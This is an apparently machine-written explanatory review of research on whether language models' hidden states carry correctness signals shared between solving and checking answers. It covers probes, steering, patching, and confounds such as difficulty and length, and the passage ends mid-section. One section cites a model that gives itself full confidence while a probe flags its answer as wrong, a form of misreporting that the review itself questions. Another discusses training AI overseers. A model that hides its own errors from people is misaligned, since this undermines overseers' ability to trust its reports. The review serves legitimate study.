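# Do language models check and solve with the same internal signals of correctness?

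## What is an internal correctness signal, and why ask whether checking and solving share it?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time by calculating which piece is likely to come next. As it does this, it produces long lists of numbers, called hidden states, which researchers can record. A small classifier given only these numbers can often predict whether the model's answer to a problem is right. An internal correctness signal is whatever in the hidden states makes this possible. Language models can also judge answers they are given, but it is not obvious whether they use the same internal features for this as for producing answers. If they do, training a model to judge answers may also make it better at solving problems.

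Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) give an example of such a signal in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with about three billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), how much milk a farmer collects in a week from 52 cows that each give 5 litres a day. The model correctly worked out 260 litres a day, but then multiplied by 30 instead of 7 and answered 7,800 litres instead of 1,820. When asked to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it answered 5. The researchers' classifier, whose output runs from 0 (looks right) to 1 (looks wrong), gave that answer 0.932. On a problem about ticket prices that the model solved correctly, its stated confidence was again 5, but the classifier's score was 0.004.

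A classifier that people fitted from outside the model told the two answers apart, but the model's own rating did not. Yuan and colleagues describe this as a model that knows it is wrong and does not say so, which goes further than the numbers support. It takes other experiments to find out whether the model uses any of what the classifier picked up.

### Reading a hidden state

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. In Qwen2.5-3B each vector has 2,048 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 36 of them in this model. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which works on each position separately. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying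 and changing model internals, point out, both steps add their output to the vector and do not replace it:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Later layers can therefore use information from earlier layers. A hidden state is this vector at one token position after one layer. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the last layer's hidden state at the last position.

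To build a probe, researchers collect hidden states from many answers, label each answer right or wrong against a reference, and fit a small classifier to predict the label. The language model itself stays fixed. Yuan and colleagues used 100 mathematics problems and took the hidden state at the last token of each written solution; Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, did something similar at the intermediate answers inside long chains of reasoning. The probe in the milk example is a logistic regression:

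p(wrong) = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state and w holds one weight for each number in h. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, sums the results, and adds a constant b. The function σ then maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. Yuan and colleagues fitted such probes at several layers and kept the best one, which for this model was the probe at layer 27.

Since w has as many numbers as h, it can be pictured as an arrow in the same space, which researchers call a direction. The further a hidden state lies along this direction, the higher its score. A simpler way to find a direction is to subtract the average hidden state of wrong answers from the average hidden state of right answers. Researchers prefer linear probes because a more flexible classifier could succeed by learning a complicated boundary that corresponds to no direction inside the model, as Goel, Bandyopadhyay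 and Shenk (2026) note in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*.

Reading correctness from hidden states with linear probes does not prove that the model has a feature for "this is wrong". *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) describes one probe that reads the answer the model is about to give and another that reads the true answer. The error detector flags an error whenever the two differ. The hidden states contain both answers, but the detector compares them, and the model itself may never do so.

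Most studies grade a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a probe scores two right answers 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong answers 0.7 and 0.2. Of the four possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer, only the pair scored 0.6 and 0.7 is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all four would leave it at 0.75, even though they would then be too low as probabilities.

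A high AUROC shows only that a probe can detect the property it was trained on, and the same probe may be poor at predicting a similar one. Goel and colleagues inserted a wrong intermediate result into chains of arithmetic and trained probes on Qwen and Llama models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. At the best layer, the probes distinguished corrupted chains from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98, but they were close to chance at predicting which of the corrupted chains would end in a wrong final answer.

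### Changing a hidden state

A probe only observes. To learn whether the model uses a direction, researchers have to alter the hidden state and watch the output.

The simplest way is steering, in which the researcher adds a multiple of a direction v to the hidden state at a chosen layer while the model writes, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. Yuan and colleagues used a variant that subtracts α times the hidden state's component along the error direction. Setting α = 1 removes that component exactly, and larger values reverse it.

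Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. The survey by Zhang and colleagues explains it with a sentence about the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle. In a clean run, the model completes the sentence with "Seattle". In a second run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which lowers the probability of "Seattle". The researcher then repeats the noisy run many times, each time restoring one hidden state from the clean run at one layer and position. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored state carried the information that the answer depends on. Researchers can repeat this for the connections between components and discard those that make no difference, to trace a circuit, the small part of the network that carries out a task.

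Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, compare patching to debugging, where a programmer pauses a program on two different inputs, copies the value of one variable from the second run into the first, and checks whether the first run then gives the second run's result. Language models have no named variables, so the paper uses a method that learns which part of the hidden state to copy and leaves the rest unchanged. The researchers warn that a patch that changes the output does not by itself prove that the model stores the variable there, because the copied values can act through pathways the model does not normally use.

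### Solving, checking and criticising

Solving means producing an answer to a problem, and checking means judging whether a given answer is right. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) illustrates the difference with the capital of France. A model fails at solving if it answers "London", and it fails at checking if it rejects "Paris" or accepts "London".

A model's ability to check an answer can differ from its ability to produce one. Davidson and colleagues taught eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters invented facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a made-up disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it. When the researchers later retrained them on a changed version of the fact, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as well. These behavioural results are compatible with checking and solving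 sharing an internal signal or using separate ones. A checker has to choose between yes and no, while a solver has to find the answer among everything it could write, so a single weak memory might be enough for checking but not for solving.

Critique is a written assessment that says what is wrong with an answer. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) proposes comparing a model's answering, checking and critiquing on one scale, the quality of the resulting answers. Answering is measured by the average quality of the model's answers, checking by the quality of the answer the model's checker rates best out of several, and critiquing by the quality of the one whose critique finds the least severe fault. If the checker picks better answers than the critiques do, it may be detecting flaws that the model cannot put into words. The comparison is not entirely fair, because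 people verify the critiques, which adds human judgement to the critique measure. Writing a critique may also improve the check, as written reasoning improves other answers.

Another distinction that applies to all the evidence is between whether an answer is right and the model's verdict on it. Campos and colleagues, who studied models judging computer programs, ask the model whether a program is correct and define its verdict as whichever of "Yes" and "No" it gives the higher probability. They determine whether the program is actually correct by running tests.

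| The answer is | The model's verdict | The verdict is |
|---|---|---|
| right | yes | correct |
| right | no | mistaken |
| wrong | yes | mistaken |
| wrong | no | correct |

The milk problem belongs in the third row if a confidence of 5 out of 5 counts as a yes. A probe for truth should mark the 7,800 litres as wrong, while a probe for the verdict should mark it as correct. On most data the two probes are hard to tell apart. Suppose a model's verdict is correct on 90 of 100 answers. A probe that reads only the verdict, and reads it perfectly, will classify 90 of the 100 answers correctly and look like a good detector of truth. It can be distinguished from a real one only on the ten answers where the verdict is wrong.

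Work on how models assess their own answers predates most of these probes. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied models of up to 52 billion parameters at the AI company Anthropic and introduced two measures. For P(True), they showed a model one of its own answers, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of "true". This needed a suitable prompt but no training. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it has proposed any answer. To get this estimate, they attached a small output unit to the model and trained the whole model along with it, so P(IK) is not a probe in the strict sense. They drew 30 answers to each question, and if 20 were right, the question entered the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I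 don't know". P(True) is a form of checking. P(IK) is harder to classify, because a model might learn how hard a question is in general and nothing about itself. Kadavath and colleagues examined this by comparing two models of similar ability, and found that each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's.

### Four senses of "shared"

Researchers can mean different things when they say that solving and checking share a signal. The claims below run from weakest to strongest.

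| Sense | Claim | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Readable in both | Hidden states carry a correctness signal during solving and during checking | Train a separate probe for each activity |
| Transfer | The signal has the same form in both | Train a probe in one activity and apply it unchanged in the other |
| Joint control | The model uses the same feature for both | Steer or patch the feature and see whether both activities change |
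| Joint training | Learning one activity changes the other | Train a model only to check or criticise, then measure how well it solves |

Evidence for a weaker sense of sharing does not establish a stronger one. Two signals may both be readable but lie along different directions, so that a probe trained on one will not transfer to the other. Yuan and colleagues found this pattern between subject areas but did not test for it between checking and solving. On Qwen2.5-7B, a probe trained on common-sense questions reached an AUROC of 0.69 on new common-sense questions, while a probe trained on mathematics reached only 0.55 on the same questions.

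Transfer doesn't show that the model uses the signal. As the survey by Zhang and colleagues puts it, "Decodability is not causality." When Yuan and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-3B away from its error direction, its accuracy rose by at most three percentage points, and at the strongest setting it fell by six. They conclude that the signal can reveal errors but can't be used to correct them. That may go too far, since a signal spread over many layers could also survive a push along one direction. In their patching experiment, blending hidden states from correct solutions into new ones in equal parts cut the same model's accuracy from 65% to zero, because the text became incoherent. An intervention that breaks both solving and checking in this way doesn't show that one signal controls both. To be evidence of control, it has to change how often the model's answers or verdicts are right while the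 model otherwise keeps working.

Even if one signal controls both checking and solving, training a model on one may not improve the other. Training could improve a model's verdicts by changing only how its last layers turn the signal into "yes" or "no", which would not help it solve problems. Solving could also improve without a shared signal, because a model that practises checking reads many worked solutions and might learn to solve from those. So even a clear gain in solving after training in checking, called a spillover, does not show that the two share a signal.

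### What depends on the answer

The question matters for training AI overseers, models that find faults in the work of other models. Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of the research organisation Transluce, argues in *Oversight Assistants: Turning Compute into Understanding* (2026) that people need overseers with superhuman skill now, and that general-purpose chatbots will not have it until AI in general is superhuman, which is too late. He therefore wants to separate skill at oversight from general capability, at least in part, which would also let groups outside the leading companies work on oversight without joining the race to build the strongest models. Training overseers by critique could improve oversight alone if critique and problem-solving use separate features, but if critique draws on the features that solve problems, each better overseer is likely to be a more capable system in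 general.

Steinhardt presented the idea in a September 2026 talk, *Oversight Foundation Models*, and Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* proposes training a dedicated model on the results of about 100,000 kinds of experiment on the system it will oversee. As evidence that the separation is possible, Steinhardt points to a specialised version of Llama-8B that outperformed the much larger GPT-4 at one oversight task, describing which inputs activate a given neuron. But describing neurons has little in common with solving mathematics problems or writing programs, whereas criticising a proof or a program is much closer to producing one. The neuron result therefore tells us little about whether checking and solving can be separated in mathematics or programming.

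## How well do a model's hidden states show whether its answer is right?

Researchers have tested the weakest of the four claims, that hidden states carry a readable correctness signal, more than the others. A probe's performance depends on the model, the task and the token whose hidden state it reads. Following one experiment from the raw text to the final score makes it easier to see why.

### From a chain of thought to an AUROC

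Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied intermediate answers in reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before giving a final answer. These models often reach an answer, recheck it and try another route, so a single problem can yield several answers, some right and some wrong. Five of the six models were R1-Distill models, which are Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters fine-tuned on reasoning written by the larger DeepSeek-R1. The sixth was QwQ-32B.

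The problems came from four sets. GSM8K has school-level word problems, MATH has harder competition problems, AIME comes from an American contest for strong school students, and KnowLogic has multiple-choice logic puzzles. For each model and set, the procedure was as follows:

1. The model solves up to 1,000 training problems, and the researchers cut each chain of thought into paragraphs at the blank lines.
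2. A paragraph with a phrase such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check" counts as the start of a new attempt. The paragraphs of one attempt form a chunk.
3. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, extracts the answer that each chunk reaches and compares it with the reference answer, which gives the label. A chunk without an answer joins the nearest chunk that has one.
4. The researchers record the hidden state after the last layer, at the last token of each chunk.
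5. They train a probe on these hidden states and labels and test it on new problems.

With R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 1,000 MATH problems gave 6,259 chunks, of which 77% had the right answer. The researchers tried linear probes and probes with one intermediate layer, then chose the smallest of the ten that did best on held-out data. The chosen probe was linear in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and problem set.

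Probes on R1-Distill-Llama-8B had an AUROC of 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, about 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on KnowLogic. Probes on larger models generally did better, and the one on R1-Distill-Qwen-32B exceeded 0.9 on AIME. But on mathematics, probes on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model generally beat those on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The AIME result is based on only 104 answers to 25 problems, and answers to the same problem are not independent.

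Accuracy would have been a poor substitute for AUROC here, because the probe for QwQ-32B reached 83% accuracy on GSM8K by labeling almost every answer correct.

The probes' outputs also worked fairly well as probabilities. Among answers with similar scores, the average gap between the score and the share of answers that were right ranged from 0.01 to 0.14. Zhang and colleagues used these scores to stop R1-Distill-Llama-8B early on MATH problems, as soon as the probe scored an intermediate answer above 0.85. This used about 24% fewer tokens, and accuracy hardly changed (88.2% against 88.6%). They infer that the model carries information about correctness that it fails to use efficiently. The result shows that the probe is useful to an outside controller. But the model may keep going simply because it learned from text that continues after reaching an answer, and it could still use the same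 information in other ways.

The signal was much weaker in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model that writes short solutions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on long chains of thought strengthens the signal, but the difference could have other causes. The chat model provided one training example per problem, while the reasoning model provided about six. A hidden state at the end of a long chain can also summarise checks that the model has already written out, and short solutions contain few of these.

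The results may also depend on which token the probe reads. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that the signal is strongest at the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, their probe had an AUROC of 0.82 at the last token of the output but 0.95 at the last token of the answer. Zhang and colleagues read only the last token of the output, so their comparison may understate how well chat models' hidden states show whether an answer is right.

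### Before the answer, in sums, in code and across the whole text

Before a model has written anything, a probe can predict to some extent whether the model's answer will be right. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, read the hidden state at the last token of the question in six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Using TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, they took the difference between the average hidden state for questions the model then answered correctly and the average for those it got wrong. They applied the resulting direction unchanged to other question sets.

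| Questions | AUROC across the six models |
|---|---|
| New TriviaQA questions | 0.73–0.83 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 |
| Single sums, such as 531 times 955 | 0.78–0.86 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 |

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that factual and arithmetic correctness may be distinct signals. The table only partly supports this, since the trivia direction works well on single sums but fails on word problems that take several steps. Their prompts also made the models answer the word problems without written reasoning, and the models got only 11% to 44% of them right. Probes trained on the word problems themselves (GSM8K) classified 65% to 67% of cases correctly, against about 50% for the trivia probes, so the hidden states contain some information about success on these problems.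 We can't infer much from these results about models that work through a problem in writing, because those models do most of the work after reading the question.

Some of the information this probe uses is available from the question alone. The researchers also trained a classifier that saw only the question's text, as encoded by a separate OpenAI model. On new trivia questions, this classifier did better than the probe for five of the six models. The probe usually did better on the other sets of factual questions and on sums, which suggests that hidden states contain additional information about the particular model.

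In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, researchers gave Gemma 2 2B, a model with about two billion parameters, additions such as 327 + 471 and used probes to read its hidden state at the equals sign. The probes predicted only the first digit of the result, where most of the model's errors occur. In the last layers, they predicted both the digit the model was about to write and the correct digit with more than 90% accuracy. Most of the error detectors were also more than 90% accurate, on a test set where guessing would give 50%.

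A probe that outputs the correct digit of a sum may be reading it from the hidden state, or it may be computing it from the two numbers being added, which the hidden state also contains. To test this, the researchers trained probes at layer 5 of 26 to read the digits of the two numbers. These probes were 88% to 100% accurate, but probes for the result became accurate only in much deeper layers. If the result probes were doing the addition, they should have been accurate as soon as both numbers were readable. The researchers cautiously conclude that the deep layers hold partial and noisy information about the correct result, which the probe refines. The test does not fully rule out that the probes do the addition, because deeper layers might also hold the two numbers in a form that is easier to add.

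Detectors trained on bare sums were still about 85% accurate on the addition steps in written solutions to GSM8K problems. When the researchers had the model redo the steps that a detector flagged, it corrected at most 11.8% of the 178 steps that were wrong. Hidden states can therefore reveal errors that the model mostly fails to fix on a second try.

The evidence from computer programs is harder to interpret. In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of right and wrong programs for the same task to four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They subtracted one hidden state from the other in each pair and took the main direction of these differences. They then scored four candidate programs along this direction and picked the one with the highest score. On HumanEval, a set of interview-style tasks, this method picked the right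 program 41% to 61% of the time, against 31% for a random choice. On the more realistic tasks of BigCodeBench, the figures were 50% to 56% against 28%.

On BigCodeBench, choosing the program to which the model gave the highest probability found the right one only 5% to 6% of the time, far less often than chance. This points to a weakness in the test. The right programs were the benchmarks' reference solutions, and language models had written all the wrong ones, so the direction may partly separate reference code from machine-written code. Ribeiro and colleagues avoided this problem in another test by ranking ten programs that the model had written itself. In an example they highlight, with Mistral-7B on HumanEval, the top-ranked program passed on 41.3% of 121 tasks and a randomly chosen one on 38.0%, a difference of four tasks.

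All these probes read a single token at a time. Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, built a larger classifier, Gnosis, that uses the last layer's hidden states at every token and the attention maps of every layer, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. Gnosis has about 5 million parameters of its own, and the language models, with 1.7 to 20 billion, stay fixed. On Qwen3-1.7B, Ghasemabadi and Niu compared Gnosis with a final-token probe of the kind Zhang and colleagues used.

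| Questions | AUROC, final-token probe | AUROC, Gnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| TriviaQA | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Ghasemabadi and Niu take this as confirmation that correctness is a property of the whole text, not of the final token. But Gnosis is also a far more flexible classifier, and it can use surface features of the whole text, such as length. The higher scores therefore show that more information is available, but they don't show that this information lies along any direction inside the model.

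A version of Gnosis trained on the 1.7-billion-parameter model also worked on a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family. Its AUROC on mathematics was 0.93, compared with 0.96 for a version trained on the larger model, so at least part of what it detects must be common to both models. Gnosis transferred best between models that write in a similar style.

### One signal or several?

A probe that does well on one task may be detecting a general sign of correctness or something specific to that task. Testing it unchanged on another task helps show which. Orgad and colleagues did this in 2024 with ten datasets and four versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Most of the transferred probes scored above chance, but a much simpler method, which takes the lowest output score the model gave to any token of its answer, did about as well. The probes beat this method mainly when the two tasks needed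 similar skills, such as recalling facts or common-sense reasoning. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several "skill-specific" signals and no universal one. Their comparison would miss a universal signal that also affects the output scores, because the simpler method would pick it up too.

The reasoning models of Zhang and colleagues don't divide so neatly by skill. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the AUROC was:

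| Trained on | Tested on GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The probes trained on mathematics do poorly on logic, but even the probe trained on logic reaches only 0.67 there, although it does well on mathematics. The scores in the last column are therefore low largely because correctness is hard to read from the hidden states in logic puzzles. The logic probe's scores were poorly calibrated as probabilities on mathematics, where they were off by 0.17 to 0.31 on average. Results for other models were less regular. For QwQ-32B, the probe trained on MATH scored 0.87 on AIME but only 0.55 on the much easier GSM8K.

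*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests why the results vary so much. The researchers gave 11 models, with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, right and wrong answers to read. Their probes had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Probes trained on one dataset and tested on another scored only 0.39 to 0.66. Training a probe on several datasets together raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models of at least a billion parameters.

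This might mean that the datasets share a signal, which a probe trained on only one of them misses because it learns that dataset's peculiarities instead. There is another explanation. In *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), the directions for different tasks are nearly perpendicular, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found the same for most of their smaller datasets. Perpendicular directions explain why single-dataset probes fail elsewhere, but they also allow a joint probe to succeed without any common signal. Suppose that d₁ points from wrong to right answers on one dataset, d₂ does so on another, and the two are perpendicular. Then

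(d₁ + d₂)·d₁ = |d₁|²  and  (d₁ + d₂)·d₂ = |d₂|²

Both are positive, so the sum of the two directions gives right answers a higher average score than wrong ones on both datasets.

Transfer also depends on the model and the layer. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), probes on a Llama model beat always guessing the more common label by 18.9 percentage points on the dataset they were trained on, and by 15.2 points on other datasets. Probes on Gemma and Qwen models did worse than that baseline, on average, on other datasets. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on plain factual statements at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements, which means they consistently reversed true and false. Probes trained on the same statements at the middle layers classified negated statements well.

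*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) makes the broadest comparison so far, covering 25 reasoning tasks. It uses probes to distinguish hidden states in chains of thought that lead to the right answer from those in chains that fail. When trained on one task and tested on another, the probes scored above chance on 587 of the 600 task pairs, though often not by much. Between tasks of the same type, the mean AUROC was 0.71 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.67 for Qwen2.5-7B. Between tasks of different types, it was 0.65 and 0.62. Probes transferred worse to and from arithmetic than to and from most other task types. A weak common signal alongside stronger task-specific ones would fit these results better than a single shared signal or entirely separate ones.

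Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, argue that models use a single signal, at least for judgements. They asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to support or oppose statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and took the direction along which its hidden states varied most at layer 28 of 48. They derived another direction from true and false statements about the alphabet, such as that one letter comes before another. The alphabet statements' positions along the two directions had a correlation of 0.995. They conclude that one axis encodes both the model's preferences and its judgements of truth. They found similar axes in seven other models of 3 to 72 billion parameters.

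Steering along this axis changed the models' verdicts and the reasoning they wrote to support them. When the researchers steered the 14-billion-parameter model towards accepting that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, it wrote that i comes before h.

The correlation of 0.995 is weaker evidence than it looks. True and false statements about the alphabet form two groups, and positions along any two directions that separate the groups cleanly will be strongly correlated, even if the directions differ. A capable model also judges such easy statements correctly almost every time, so they cannot show whether the axis tracks the truth or the model's judgment. Smaller models are more informative because they make more mistakes. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, for example, the axis matched the model's own responses better than it matched the truth, so it seems to represent the model's judgment.

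Probes that predict a model's verdict on its own answers do not always transfer between tasks. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a probe trained on a task about whether one sentence follows from another predicted verdicts on trivia with an AUROC of 0.93, but a probe trained on trivia reached only 0.59 on the sentence task.

Even if a model uses a common axis for verdicts, it could still have several signals of correctness. It might represent correctness differently in each kind of task, and convert this into a common yes-or-no form only when a prompt asks for a judgement. Lu and colleagues expect their axis to matter little when a model simply computes 3 + 8, because that task doesn't call for a verdict. They did not test this, but if they are right, checking depends on an axis that solving hardly uses.

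Probes can therefore predict correctness from hidden states both when models solve problems, as in the work on reasoning and arithmetic, and when they assess programs that others wrote. This meets the weakest test of whether solving and checking share a signal. It doesn't show whether a probe trained during solving would work during checking, or whether the probes detect correctness itself rather than something that accompanies it, such as how easy the problem is.

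## Do the probes read correctness, or difficulty and surface cues?

Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each, getting question A right nine times and question B right once. A probe that detects only which question is easier gives all the answers to A the same high score and all the answers to B the same low one. The ten right and ten wrong answers form 100 pairs to rank, each with one right and one wrong answer.

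| Right answer to | Wrong answer to | Pairs | Higher score | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 9 × 9 = 81 | right answer | 81 |
| A | A | 9 × 1 = 9 | tie | 4.5 |
| B | B | 1 × 9 = 9 | tie | 4.5 |
| B | A | 1 × 1 = 1 | wrong answer | 0 |

AUROC counts a tie as half, so the probe scores 90 out of 100, or 0.90. But it does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones within question A or question B, so its AUROC on each is 0.5.

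Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula for this:

pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within questions) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between questions)

Here λ is the share of pairs in which both answers are to the same question. In the example, λ is 0.18, and the formula gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × (81/82) = 0.90. If researchers collect only one answer per question, λ is zero, so even a perfect pooled AUROC can't show that a probe distinguishes right from wrong answers to the same question.

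### How much difficulty alone can explain

Bulut measured how well difficulty alone predicts correctness, using 192,315 public solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 mathematics problems. Each solution's score was the share of the model's other attempts at the same problem that were correct. Most problems had only one other attempt. Although the score uses neither the question nor the solution, its AUROC was 0.873, within the range reported by studies of probes on reasoning models.

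Bulut also rebuilt a published probe that predicts success from the first four tokens of a solution. The data were 256 solutions by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to each of 128 MATH problems. The pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the published 0.84. When Bulut applied the same probe within each of the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong solutions, the AUROC fell to 0.496. It stayed near chance at all ten points tested in the first 512 tokens.

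A probe trained on pooled data might miss a weak signal about the individual attempt, so Bulut trained another after subtracting each problem's average hidden state. Its best within-problem AUROC was 0.556. Most of the signal came from three problems that the model rarely got wrong, and for two of them the wrong solutions were much shorter than the right ones.

Bulut predicts that Zhang and colleagues' results will also shrink substantially under a within-problem test. This is plausible but untested. A solution usually contains no answer to judge after four tokens, whereas Zhang and colleagues probe the hidden state just after the model has reached an intermediate answer.

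### Removing a known cue

Researchers who have only one answer per question can instead try to remove the cue from the hidden states. Di Cicco (2026) did this for prompt length in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*. Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote one program for each of 444 programming tasks, and a probe read the hidden state at the last prompt token, before the model had written any code. Long prompts tend to describe harder tasks, so prompt length alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.657.

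The method is called residualisation. For each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state, Di Cicco fitted a straight line that predicts the number from the prompt's length n, and kept only what the line failed to predict:

residual = h − (a + b·n)

Here h is the number in question, and a and b are the line's intercept and slope, fitted on the training tasks only. A linear probe trained on the residuals can't use a linear relationship with length. Its AUROC was 0.842, compared with 0.881 for the probe trained on the original hidden states.

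Length therefore explains little of the probe's success, but difficulty could still explain all of it. Residualisation removes only the linear effect of the cue that the researcher names. Tasks of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty, and Di Cicco did not adjust for the benchmark's ratings of easy, medium and hard. No adjustment could let the probe distinguish between programs written for the same task, because the hidden state at the end of the prompt is the same for all of them. The probe would give them all the same score, so its AUROC within a task would be exactly 0.5. It predicts whether this model tends to succeed at the task, which may be useful, but not whether a particular program is correct.

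Residualisation can also remove too much. If wrong answers are long because the model's reasoning went astray, some of the hidden states' information about the error will vary with length, and the adjustment will discard it. An alternative is to compare only answers of similar length. *Grounding Probes* (2026) did this for probes that detect whether a response is supported by its source documents. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.664, but comparing responses within ten length bands lowered the probe's AUROC only from 0.894 to 0.881. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), however, simple length statistics often matched or outperformed sophisticated methods for detecting false statements.

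The choice of questions can also introduce a surface cue. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* describes test sets that mix easy questions with questions about events after the model's training data ends. The model gets nearly all the recent ones wrong, so a probe can predict correctness just by detecting mentions of 2025. The paper's remedy is to add obscure questions about earlier events, which the model also gets wrong.

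### Cues in the answer and errors in the labels

Once the model has written an answer, the answer provides more cues. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3 models to write the conclusion that follows from a set of premises, and trained probes on the hidden states to predict whether the conclusion was right. For comparison, they trained a classifier on ten features of the visible text, such as its length, its format and whether it was complete.

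| Labels | AUROC, ten visible features | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0.870 | 0.856 |
| Judged by two strong models, strict standard (4B model) | 0.947 | 0.818 |
| Judged by two strong models, lenient standard (4B model) | 0.970 | 0.837 |

Adding the hidden states to the visible features did not help. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and unfinished conclusions, which a reader could spot without understanding the logic. Even before the answer began, four simple measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat every probe on new kinds of problem.

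The first row of the table shows a separate problem, which is that the labels depend partly on the surface of the text. Keyword matching marks a conclusion as right if it shares enough words with the reference, so a probe that picks up the same surface features will seem to detect correctness. Testing the probe on new problems doesn't expose this, because the labels there have the same flaw. When the two judges replaced keyword matching, the share of conclusions that counted as right under the strict standard fell from 15.7% to 5.5%.

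Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found a different labelling error in an earlier version of the same work. That version limited the model to 224 tokens per answer on GSM8K, and 60.6% of the answers were marked correct. With 448 tokens on the same kind of problem, 94.2% of the answers that gave a readable result were correct. Many of the answers marked wrong had been cut off by the token limit, so a probe trained on those labels could succeed by detecting long solutions.

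Hidden states contain plenty of such irrelevant information. In *GRADE*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a model answer questions with and without retrieved documents, then plotted its last-layer hidden states in two dimensions. The points separated clearly by whether the model had been given documents, but not by whether its answers were right. The hidden states may still have encoded correctness, since a two-dimensional plot shows only the most prominent differences and a probe can use weaker ones. But a probe trained to detect correctness could easily pick up a more prominent difference instead.

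The right and wrong programs in Ribeiro's 2025 study also differed in structure and variable names. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) held style nearly constant by introducing a single fault into a correct program, such as changing a plus to a minus. They tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On BigCodeBench, a direction fitted to these controlled pairs separated such pairs with high accuracy, but did not work for ranking the benchmark's ordinary candidate programs. The direction may detect that an edit looks out of place, which would not help with a program that is wrong from the start but reads naturally. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) also made small edits to programs, but concluded that their probes detect more than style. They studied six diffusion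 models, which write by repeatedly filling in a partly masked text. Their probes had no consistent advantage over the models' own confidence.

### A checking task with a constant output

Villuri and colleagues concluded that the usual design could not settle whether hidden states contain more information than the answer shows, so they built a checking task to remove the problem. They wrote out 30 patterns of logical argument on 20 topics each, producing 600 sets of premises. Each set appeared once with its true conclusion and once with a foil that differed by a single change in meaning. In one foil, the words "application" and "module" were swapped in a sentence about which one builds and which one has passed its tests. The model had to answer only YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed.

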